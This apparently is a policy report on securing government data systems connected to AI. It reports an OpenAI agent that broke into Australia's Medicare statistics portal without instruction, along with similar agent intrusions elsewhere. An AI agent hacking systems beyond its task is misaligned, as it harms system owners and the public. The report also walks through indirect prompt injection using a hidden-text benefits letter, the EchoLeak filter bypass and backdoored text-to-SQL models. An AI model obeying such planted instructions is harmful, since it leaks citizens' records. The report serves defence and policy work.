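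OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme, though nobody had told it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. It puts the intrusion between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

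Anyone could request a report through a form on the website. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through that form, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back.

The consequences were mild. The portal held "non-sensitive" statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage", SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). But the agent could run instructions on a government machine, and how far an intruder could go from there depends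 on what that machine is connected to.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the intrusion from OpenAI. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, OpenAI emailed an agency inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first read the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Albanese's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and he told the public on 23 September.

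He described it as the first known case of an AI hacking a government network (CNN, 2026, *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*). More cases emerged within days. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also entered websites of the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (Gibson, 2026, *More rogue AI attacks reported*). In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that agents from several providers had reached personal data and confidential material at Indian organisations during research and testing (Whitehead, 2026, *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*). That is worse than the Australian case, where the agent seems not to have seen anyone's details.

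Canada's cases are less clear. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) reported an attempted hack based on an outside firm's claim. In December, Canada confirmed a breach of its military export permit system during a series of attacks on federal networks in which investigators suspect AI was used. The government had not confirmed whether any data was exposed, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Canada's Military Export Permit System in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack* (2026).

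### How far can a model get on its own?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure what attackers could do with AI by having models attack simulated company networks. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and the models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

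The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended, and nobody was defending the network. A real ministry might notice an intruder and cut off the connection.

The institute's undefended network is a fairer model than it first appears for an agency with weak monitoring. The attackers in the American and French breaches also began with some access, through stolen logins, and the defenders took weeks or months to notice. The result is less informative for an agency that limits how much data one account can copy and employs someone to watch the alarms.

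### Old weaknesses, and AI on the defenders' side

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found that attackers who use AI mostly exploit old weaknesses, and the Mexican evidence fits this pattern. SOCRadar lists unsupported systems, reused passwords and poorly separated networks among the causes of the intrusion, and a Dragos analyst told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that Claude had sped it up "by rapidly applying known offensive techniques". The attackers broke into several of the agencies by hand. Other attackers in Mexico stole data with no reported use of AI. The government's digital agency acknowledged that they had used valid logins and that some of the systems involved were more than 20 years old, TV Azteca reported.

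Monterrey's water utility is the most encouraging case. The attackers got into its office network in January, and Claude identified a gateway to the equipment that runs the water system. Claude tried lists of likely passwords on the gateway's login page, but none worked, and the attackers never reached the equipment. SOCRadar attributes this to the utility's prompt patching, good maintenance and careful handling of passwords. So ordinary precautions held against an attacker with AI, at least against the models of that time.

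The qualification matters because the attacks on record used weaker models than the best ones now available. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Anthropic says the hacking operations it described in September did not use its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Even so, one Chinese-speaking group that included undergraduates used Claude to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists. If zero-days become easy to find, patching known flaws will stop fewer attacks than it did in Monterrey.

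Defenders can search for flaws with the same tools, and they have the advantage of seeing their own source code and settings, which attackers usually have to guess. Even the Australian incident led to a repair, as the agency closed the hole that an agent had found in a government server. But after a flaw is found, someone still has to write the fix, test it and install it on a machine that people are using. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that the patching can itself cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such patching.

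Legacy systems suffer most in this contest between attackers and defenders. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Anthropic reports that the criminals it observed habitually race to exploit such flaws. An agency with modern software can install the patch that day, but one whose supplier stopped issuing patches years ago cannot, so the defenders' discoveries help only its attackers.

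### Holding back the AI does not protect the data

The attacks in these cases went through flaws and reused passwords at the Mexican agencies, a remote-access system at the North African authority, and a public form at Services Australia. None went through an AI system that the government had connected to its own records. If a government postpones its own AI project, its databases will still be exposed to attackers who use AI.

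Attackers' use of AI affects both sides of the argument over whether to secure national data systems before connecting AI to them. It removes one reason to wait, the belief that the data is safe in the meantime. Putting security first protects citizens only if engineers use the delay to make repairs.

The risk of exposing records through a new connection is still a reason to wait, and attackers' use of AI makes it a stronger one in one respect. Attackers searching by hand might not have noticed a badly configured connection for a while. AI agents that probe a hundred websites for a few thousand dollars will find it sooner.

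Attackers' use of AI weakens the case for using an AI launch as leverage to get security work funded. Tying the money to the launch was reasonable when the work could wait for the launch timetable. If AI has made attacks easier and they are already under way, the repairs need money now, whether or not there is a launch.

A rule that national data systems must be secured before AI is connected to them need not stop engineers from using AI to secure them. They can have a model examine a system's code and settings, or attack a test copy filled with made-up records, without giving it any citizen's data. The rule restricts access to the data, and most of the flaws are in the software around it.

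### A security check goes out of date

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that the two companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, and lets a computer prove its identity to another. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

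Suppose an assessor had approved a tax database on 4 December, after confirming that it encrypted its records and connections with approved algorithms. The next day, the assumption behind that approval might no longer be true, even though nobody had changed the system. The assessor would have no way to find out, because the list of weak algorithms is secret.

The announcement does not mean that anyone can now read encrypted tax files. Both companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. Britain's cyber agency, which US officials had briefed, told The Record that the discovery is genuine and concerns algorithms now in use, but that it saw no immediate danger. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand future quantum computers, so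 the remaining question is how fast agencies can adopt them. Both companies have brought forward their move to those standards to the first half of 2027, and on 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up theirs.

Citizen data is hard to protect against this kind of change because it stays useful for so long. A government can't replace a person's date of birth, parents or medical history the way a bank replaces a card number. An eavesdropper can keep copies of encrypted records until someone finds a way to read them, so switching algorithms in 2027 would not protect copies made in 2024. Data exchange layers such as Estonia's X-Road send encrypted requests over the public internet, where they can be copied, although nothing published so far links the new weaknesses to X-Road.

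Attackers' abilities have advanced just as quickly. In April 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos Preview beat the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December two models had beaten its hardened network. If an American agency passed its security assessment in April 2026, and its assessors reasonably assumed that no AI could get through a hardened network unaided, the three-year authorisation rule would let it rely on that judgement until April 2029.

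Checking the system once, before launch, is therefore not enough. The approval needs an expiry date, and it should end early if, for example, an algorithm is broken or a model defeats defences like the agency's own. Someone also needs the power to disconnect the AI when the approval lapses, even though staff and citizens will by then depend on the service, as federal offices depended on the American personnel systems.

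A staged rollout already includes repeated checks, but usually only when access widens. An agency that stayed at the second stage for two years would have no check due even as the threat changed, so it also needs scheduled reviews.

A sensible baseline would require the agency to fix reused passwords and unpatched servers before launch. The agency can fix these now, and they let the attacker into most of the Mexican networks. The baseline would also require that engineers be able to replace a cryptographic algorithm without rebuilding the system. Many legacy systems would fail this requirement because their programmers wrote the algorithm into the code decades ago. Supporters of the parallel order can argue that waiting makes no sense if security is never finished. That is a good objection to a baseline that demands a permanent guarantee, but it doesn't justify launching with weaknesses the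 agency can already fix.

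## How can an AI system with access to citizen records be turned against its owner?

A government that connects AI to its records creates a new weakness, because an outsider who can send text to the model may be able to direct it. The outsider can send the text through a web form, an email or an uploaded file, without needing a login.

### A letter to the benefits office

Suppose a benefits office gives its case officers an AI assistant that can read the documents claimants upload, look up records in the claims database and post replies to a claimant's online account. Its database login gives it access to every claimant's records, because the engineers couldn't know in advance whose file an officer would open.

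A claimant uploads a letter from his landlord. On screen it looks like an ordinary confirmation of the rent. It also contains a paragraph in tiny white type, which a person would not see but software extracts with the rest. The hidden text is an instruction to any AI handling the letter to add other claimants' names, addresses and bank details to its reply.

An officer opens the claim and asks the assistant to check the letter and answer the claimant. The theft then takes four steps:

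1. The assistant's software assembles a prompt, which is the whole text that the model works from. It joins the office's standing instructions, the officer's request and the text of the letter, including the hidden paragraph.
2. The model treats the hidden paragraph as part of its task and asks the database for other claimants' records.
3. The database checks which account is asking. That account may see every claimant, so the database returns the records.
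4. The model puts the records into the reply, and the claimant reads them in his own online account.

The claimant would not need to steal a password or exploit a fault in the database. The log would record an authorised account running a valid query while an authorised officer was at work. The attack could fail if the model ignored the paragraph in the letter, but the claimant could easily try again with another letter.

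Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the assistant himself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. A ministry that tests only whether its chatbot can be made to say something offensive is testing for jailbreaking, and will learn little about its exposure to attacks like the landlord's letter.

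### Three conditions and a confused deputy

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data in this way. The system has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails. In the benefits office, the three conditions are met by the claims database, the landlord's letter and the reply.

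Most companies, if they were careful, could avoid letting one AI system read messages from strangers, see private records and send messages out. This is harder for a benefits office, because its ordinary work is to read what strangers send, compare it with private records and write back.

Untrusted text can come from government databases as well as uploaded files. Citizens wrote much of what is in these databases, such as the explanation in an appeal or the description of a change in circumstances, so an assistant that reads only internal records may still read untrusted text.

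This problem is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, which had permission to write to its owner's billing file. A user asked the compiler to save its output under that file's name. The user didn't have permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", meaning a program that has more authority than its user and can be tricked into using that authority for them. The benefits assistant is also a confused deputy, because the claimant can't query the database himself but can get the assistant to do it.

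### Why Britain's cyber agency doubts that anyone can close the hole

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem before. Most programs query databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form, perhaps where a surname should go, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. For years attackers used this to steal the contents of databases through ordinary web pages.

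Programmers can now reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it and sends the surname separately. The database never treats the contents of the gap as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, technical director David C argues that engineers cannot keep commands and data apart in a language model as they can in a database, which handles the two differently. The model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label part of the stream as data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but the underlying technology still makes no such distinction. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection was.

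He therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and designing the surrounding system on the assumption that someone will eventually confuse the model. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, the task may not suit a language model.

His claim is about present models, and he words it as a strong likelihood. Someone may yet invent a model that separates instructions from data, but a government that connects a current model to its records can't plan on that. The history he tells is also discouraging. Programmers knew about SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of stolen data.

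The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which Ireland's cyber agency, NCSC-IE, wrote for public bodies, describes the same inability to tell legitimate instructions from malicious content. It also tells public bodies to resolve the risks they identify during design and development before they deploy. The agency presumably means that bodies should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since it supports AI adoption across the public sector and a literal reading of the two statements would rule out any assistant that reads letters from the public. That leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

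### Known cases

The best-documented flaw of this kind in a commercial product is EchoLeak. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions from their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flaw from the work of Aim Security, the security company that reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim Security published its findings in June.

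In the demonstration, an outsider sent an employee an email that looked like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions in it. Copilot then put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's screen loaded the image without a click, and the request for it carried the details to the attacker. The attacker could have reached whatever Copilot could read on that employee's behalf.

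Microsoft had three safeguards against this. One program screened incoming text for injected instructions, another removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved addresses limited where images could come from. The researchers got past all three, bypassing the address list by sending the request through a Microsoft service that was on it.

Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the tool's own servers, so the user's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its network. A ministry that watches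 its own connections for stolen data could miss such a theft, though a cap on how many records the assistant can read would still limit how much was stolen.

Researchers have continued to find flaws of this type. In April 2026 the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reported that Capsule Security had extracted corporate data from agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce by entering text in public forms. Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches. In August Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw, which attackers could trigger with a crafted link, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The flaws in the public forms are more relevant to governments, because many citizens write to them through forms.

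### The helpdesk database

In 2025 General Analysis built a demonstration that closely resembles the benefits office example. It stored a customer helpdesk's records in a database from Supabase, a company whose databases many small software developers use, and an AI agent could query them through a connector.

Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes three parties with different levels of access. Customers could only create their own support tickets, using a public form. The human support worker could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables. The developer's AI agent used a master account that could run any query on any table.

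The researchers put instructions in a support ticket. When the developer asked the agent to show the latest ticket, it followed those instructions, reading private data and writing it into the ticket, where the customer could see it. The support worker with the same ticket had no way to leak that data.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes some of the coverage. The company had received no report of a customer losing data this way, and it says its row-level rules, which decide which rows of a table each account may see, remained fully in force. Pomerium, which sells access-control software, replies that the master account bypasses those rules by design. Both can be right, because the rules worked for the accounts they covered, but the developer had given the agent the master account, which is exempt from them.

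Supabase also concedes that no security team would have approved the set-up, but says "there are no security teams in vibe coding", the practice of building software by describing it to an AI. Governments do have security teams, but so did the American personnel office, whose assessors approved systems that lacked a required login protection.

### Has it happened to a government?

The nearest case is in a Connecticut court. In late July 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against a medical company filed documents containing hidden instructions in white, 3-point type. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reported that they told any AI reviewing the filing to agree with it. A member of the court's staff noticed odd blank spaces. Judge Walter Spader Jr. said the court does not use AI to process documents, so the instructions had no effect. The man called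 his filing an audit of the court's systems. The judge called it "serious litigation abuse" and took away his right to file electronically, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026).

The man needed no technical skill beyond changing the colour and size of some text. The court caught him because a person looked at the page and noticed the blank space. An office that sends uploads straight to an assistant would lose that check, since the software extracts only the words.

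No government appears to have reported losing citizen records through prompt injection. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because one would look like normal use in the logs, and the Irish agency's survey found that few public bodies had any monitoring designed for AI. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) warns American state and local governments that the threat to them is probably growing as they adopt AI, and reports that attackers are already testing prompt injection to steal sensitive information.

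Smith (2026) reports in *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* that Massachusetts officials say resident data is safe with the state's AI assistant, while advocates have concerns. Outsiders could better judge such assurances if officials published which records the assistant's account can open and whose text it reads.

Once an assistant can act, an attacker can do more than steal data. NCSC-IE describes an imaginary tax authority whose AI agents sort cases and trigger refunds. A criminal exploits a flaw in the software that coordinates the agents, makes them skip the fraud checks, and collects refunds on a large scale while copying taxpayers' data. This attack begins with an ordinary software flaw instead of a hidden instruction, but in both cases the damage depends on how much the agents are allowed to do.

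### Models that write database queries

A model that turns an official's question into SQL reintroduces the old problem of injection attacks in a new form. Natanzi and Tang point out that the model may write a harmful query, and that text stored in the database may enter the model's prompt and act as an instruction.

Before the present generation of AI assistants existed, Xutan Peng and colleagues tested six commercial applications that translated questions into database queries. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* reports that they got all six to produce malicious code that could leak data or overload the database. They also tampered with the training of four openly available models so that a trigger would make them produce a harmful query. This worked every time, and the models performed as well as before on normal questions, so a ministry that checked only for accuracy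 would have missed the tampering.

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Rodrigo Pedro and colleagues tested two ways to attack a chatbot that can query a website's database. They built web applications with such chatbots using LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software. In the first attack, they got the model to run queries that the developer's instructions forbade. In the second, they planted text in a database record, and when the chatbot later read it while helping another user, it acted against that user. The attacks worked on a range of language models.

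Today's models are much harder to manipulate than those of 2023, so attack success rates from that period are a poor guide to a system launched now. Two defences that Pedro and colleagues proposed remain more relevant because neither depends on how capable the model is. One is to restrict the database account's permissions. The other is to put a program between the model and the database that rewrites each query so that it can reach only the current user's rows.

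Text that a citizen typed into a record can't influence a model that never reads it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a model can write a database query from a trusted user's question without seeing the result. An official who asks how many pensioners in a district lack a doctor would get a table straight from the database. However, the official would get no plain-language summary, and the model couldn't notice if its query returned nonsense. The account that runs the query still needs to be limited to the permissions required for its task, and even a truthful answer can reveal private information.

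### What filters can and cannot do

The easiest defence to buy is a filter that blocks incoming text resembling an injected instruction. Developers can also train the model to resist such instructions, or surround outside text with markers and a warning. Supabase tried such warnings, tested them on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with a second model to spot dangerous content. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it.

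The best evidence on published defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, which tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors had mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of known attacks and reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead used automated search to keep changing the attacks to find ones that worked, and beat most of the 12 defences more than 90 percent of the time. In a separate prize competition, about 500 people attacked the defences by hand and defeated all of them.

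These attackers had many attempts and good feedback, which a claimant uploading letters would not have, so the results don't reliably estimate how often an attack on a benefits office would work. They are still good evidence that a defence's low failure rate on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will hold against a determined attacker.

Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers tried to inject instructions into the model's work. They succeeded about 5 percent of the time with a single attempt, about a third of the time within ten attempts, and 63 percent of the time within a hundred. If each attempt had been an independent 5 percent chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded almost every time, so the model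 must have resisted some attacks consistently. Newer models may do better. But a service with millions of users could receive enough malicious letters that some succeed, even if each has only a small chance.

Willison writes that makers of commercial filters often advertise that they catch 95 percent of attacks, which is "very much a failing grade" in web security. If a filter misses one attack in twenty, and each attempt is independent, a person who uploads 20 letters, each containing a different attack, has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attackers and because failed attempts can alert the monitoring team. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and failed tool calls so that the team can spot these attempts.

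### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A more dependable approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions and to limit the damage when it does. The protections that matter here are ordinary software, which applies the same rules whatever the model has read.

**Permissions in the database.** The office can set the database to restrict which rows the assistant may see, based on who is using it and which case is open. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer: while a model handles text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. In the benefits office, the assistant could open only the claimant's own file while reading his letter. The hidden paragraph could still fool the assistant, but the database would not return anyone else's records.

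Limiting the assistant to the officer's own permissions is a weaker safeguard. In the EchoLeak demonstration, Copilot had only the employee's access, but confidential files were still within reach. If an officer has national access, malicious instructions in any letter the assistant reads could use that access.

An assistant with permission to read only one file can't search many claims for patterns, such as 40 claimants who share one bank account, as fraud investigators do. The office would need a second tool for fraud that doesn't read uploaded letters.

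Engineers can write the permitted queries in advance as templates and let the model choose one and fill in the gaps, as Estonia's X-Road requires of its members. The database then treats whatever the model supplies as data rather than instructions, the same separation that prevents SQL injection. A model can still run a permitted template too often. An officer may need one person's address, but an agent that can run the same template for every number in the register could collect them all, so templates need a cap on lookups. Officials also lose the ability to ask free-form questions, which made the AI attractive.

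A read-only account can't delete a pension record or redirect a payment, but it can still expose data to a thief. Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode. In the helpdesk demonstration, the agent leaked data by writing it into a ticket. Read-only access would have blocked that route, and the attacker would have needed another way to get the data out.

Supabase's advice removes one of the three conditions, the private data. It recommends never connecting an AI agent to a live database, and using test copies or anonymised records instead. This works for software developers, but not for a benefits office that wants help with real claims.

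The office can keep untrusted text out of some tools, such as one that helps staff search its own rulebook, but not out of a tool built to read claimants' letters.

The remaining option is to close the channel through which data can leave. Willison notes that suppliers have usually fixed such flaws this way. In the benefits office, engineers could stop the assistant from posting replies and let it show drafts only to the officer, on a screen that doesn't load outside images or links. Channels are easy to overlook, however. Microsoft had tried to block them before EchoLeak, but one of its own services provided a way through. Cutting off the assistant's network access entirely would leave fewer channels to miss.

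An official can approve each query or message before the assistant sends it. Supabase recommends this, but warns that people tire of approving requests and that a harmful instruction may sit outside the visible part of the screen. Supabase also warns in its user instructions that some software answers confirmation requests automatically, and calls the requests "a guardrail, not a guarantee".

SkillsFuture Singapore's 30,000 cases a quarter come to nearly 480 every working day. If each case needed one approval that took a minute, one person would spend a full day approving requests, nearly all of them legitimate, and would probably soon stop reading them carefully. Approval is more useful for rare actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as changing the bank account that receives a pension.

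The most ambitious defence redesigns the assistant so that untrusted text can't control what it does. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed such a design, called CaMeL, in 2025. One model sees only the officer's request, which is trusted, and writes a short program listing the steps to take. A second model reads the untrusted letter and pulls out facts such as the rent, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against written rules before sending it anywhere.

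In the benefits office, the first model would plan to extract the rent from the letter, compare it with the claim and draft a reply. The hidden paragraph could not add a step, because the plan would be set before any model read the letter. If other claimants' bank details still ended up in the draft, a rule against sending one person's data to another would block the reply.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, into which testers can inject instructions. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with a mathematical guarantee that its security rules held. The same assistant without the defence completed 84 percent with no guarantee. That loss seems modest for an assistant handling sensitive records, though real claims are messier than AgentDojo's tasks. Someone also has to write and maintain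 the rules, and a rule that is too loose lets data through.

Even CaMeL doesn't stop an attacker from changing what an answer says. The hidden paragraph could cause the second model to report a higher rent than the letter gives. No data would leave the system, and every step would follow the plan, but the officer would decide the claim on a false figure. The Connecticut litigant similarly wanted a favourable reading of his own document. The only dependable remedy is for the officer to read the letter, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

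### Which weaknesses justify waiting

A useful security baseline would govern what the assistant can reach, because requiring a model to be immune to hidden instructions would block every launch. An assessor can check a database account's permissions before and after launch, and the result doesn't depend on the next attacker's skill. NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* takes a similar approach. It asks public bodies whether a project clearly states which data is out of bounds, and tells them to define readiness criteria before testing starts. The guidelines are advisory, so a body that doesn't meet them can still launch.

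A government has good reason to delay the connection until engineers have fixed the weaknesses they know how to fix. Where no fix is known, delay doesn't help, and the government has to choose between a narrower connection and none. The table sorts the weaknesses by whether a fix is known, using the benefits office as the test case.

| Weakness | What helps | Before launch |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's account can read every claimant | Database rules that confine it to the open case | Closable |
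| The account can change or delete records | Read-only access | Closable, if the assistant only needs to read |
| The model can write any query it likes | Fixed templates with a cap on lookups | Closable, at the cost of free-form questions |
| A query-writing model reads text that citizens typed into records | Send results straight to the official | Closable, at the cost of summaries |
| The assistant can send messages or open web pages | Take those tools away while it handles outside text | Closable, if staff send the replies |
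| Data leaves by a route nobody thought of, such as an image that loads itself | No network access where possible; approved addresses and monitoring elsewhere | Reducible only |
| A hidden instruction gets past the filter | Filters, training, marking outside text, logging failed attempts | Reducible only |
| Officials approve requests without reading them | Fewer approvals, kept for costly actions | Reducible only |
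| Hidden text distorts the summary of the document it sits in | An official reads the original | No known fix while staff rely on the summary |
| The model has no firm boundary between instructions and data | Designs such as CaMeL limit the damage | No known fix |

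## What can leak through an AI system's answers and the copies it makes?

The benefits office's assistant could also give away private facts when nobody has tried to fool it and every answer it gives is true. Suppose the office lets council workers put questions to it. They may not open anyone's file, and the assistant refuses to give any count below ten, because a count of one or two would point to particular people. A council worker asks:

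- How many residents of Ashby parish receive disability benefit? The assistant answers 47.
- How many residents of Ashby parish, leaving out anyone born on 3 March 1961, receive disability benefit? The assistant answers 46.

The worker knows that her neighbour is the only person in the parish with that birthday. Leaving him out lowered the count of people on disability benefit by one, so she learns that he receives it. If both answers had been 47, she would have learned that he doesn't.

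Statisticians call this differencing. The office could program the assistant to refuse a question that differs from an earlier one by a single person, but two colleagues could get around this by asking one question each from separate accounts. The same leak can also happen over time. If the worker asks the first question on Monday and again on Friday, and the only change is that one person has moved in, the two totals reveal the newcomer's status.

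Publishing only grouped figures doesn't reliably prevent this either. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a protest also signed by six other researchers, imagines a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To protect the firms, the statistics office publishes only totals that combine two of them. With invented figures, the totals might be 42 staff at the northern firms, 28 at the southern firms, 50 at the breweries, and 38 at the publicly owned firms, which are the northern brewery and the southern bottler. Anyone can use these four totals to calculate how many staff each firm has.

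Adding the total for breweries to the total for publicly owned firms gives 88, which counts the northern brewery twice and each southern firm once. Subtracting the southern total leaves 60, so the northern brewery employs 30 people. Subtraction then gives the figures for the other three firms.

### Enough questions can rebuild the whole column

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that someone who asks enough counting questions about a database can rebuild nearly all of a secret column, even if every answer is slightly wrong. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof.

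A database holds records on n people. The attacker knows ordinary facts about each person, such as age and street, and wants to learn one secret bit for each, which is 1 if the person receives a particular benefit and 0 if not. She can only ask how many of the people who fit some description have a 1, and the description can't name anyone. The true answer is the sum of φ(zᵢ) × bᵢ over all n people, where zᵢ is what she knows about person i, bᵢ is that person's secret bit, and φ(zᵢ) is 1 if the person fits the description and 0 otherwise. The system's answer is off by at most E.

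Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of n people and answers counting questions about them with an error of at most E. An attacker who asks a number of random questions proportional to n will, with high probability, recover the secret bits of all but at most a constant multiple of E² people. The attack succeeds when E is well below √n, because E² is then a small share of n.

If an attacker's guess at a column is wrong about d people, a random question will cover roughly half of them. The mistakes partly cancel out, but the total predicted from the guess will still typically differ from the true total by about √d. If √d is clearly larger than E, the maximum error in the system's answers, some answer will contradict the guess and the attacker can discard it. The remaining guesses are wrong about roughly E² people. Linear programming, a standard method for solving large sets of constraints,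 finds one of these guesses quickly.

In a town of 10,000 people, √n is 100. If the answers are off by at most 10, the attacker gets about 100 people wrong, or 1 percent, ignoring the constant. She needs some multiple of 10,000 questions. That is impractical by hand, but a script asking one question a second would get through 10,000 in under three hours.

An assistant that accepts any question is close to ideal for this attack. Cohen and colleagues note that counts of people who share a few ordinary traits, such as brown hair and an August birthday, are enough, so the questions don't need to be truly random. An official can describe any such group, and the model will turn the description into a query. X-Road's fixed templates would allow far fewer descriptions. Some questions, such as simple breakdowns in which each person appears once, are also safer than others.

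Working out individual records from totals is a danger when an assistant gives totals to people who are not allowed to see the records behind them, such as councils, researchers, other ministries or the public. An official who is already allowed to open every file gains nothing from it. The attack also requires background facts about the population, which someone with access to a population register would have.

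Some of the same researchers rebuilt data from Diffix, a commercial query system designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory suggests is necessary. Adding more noise than √n does not guarantee protection either. A system that answers every question from a random half of the records has errors of about that size, yet it may reveal everything about the people in that half.

### Differential privacy and its price

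Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any answer can reveal about one person. Dwork, Nissim and two colleagues defined it in 2006. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A system M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

So changing that one person's record must barely change how likely any answer is, and a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, the answers can multiply the odds of any belief about a person by at most e, or about 2.7. If the council worker thought there was a 10 percent chance that her neighbour received the benefit, the answers could raise her estimate to at most about 23 percent.

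For a count, the system meets this limit by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale, which equals the average size of the error, is 1/ε. Each answer uses some ε, and the amounts add up, so the office must set a total, called the privacy budget. If it divides a budget of 1 equally among 100 counts, each count gets an ε of 0.01, and its noise has a scale of 1/0.01, or 100. About one answer in twenty will be off by more than 300.

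A random error of about 100 hardly matters for a count of 200,000 pensioners, where it is 0.05 percent, but it ruins a count of 40 people with a rare disease. About a third of the time, the answer would be below zero. The statistics therefore become least useful for small groups, whose members most need protection because they are few.

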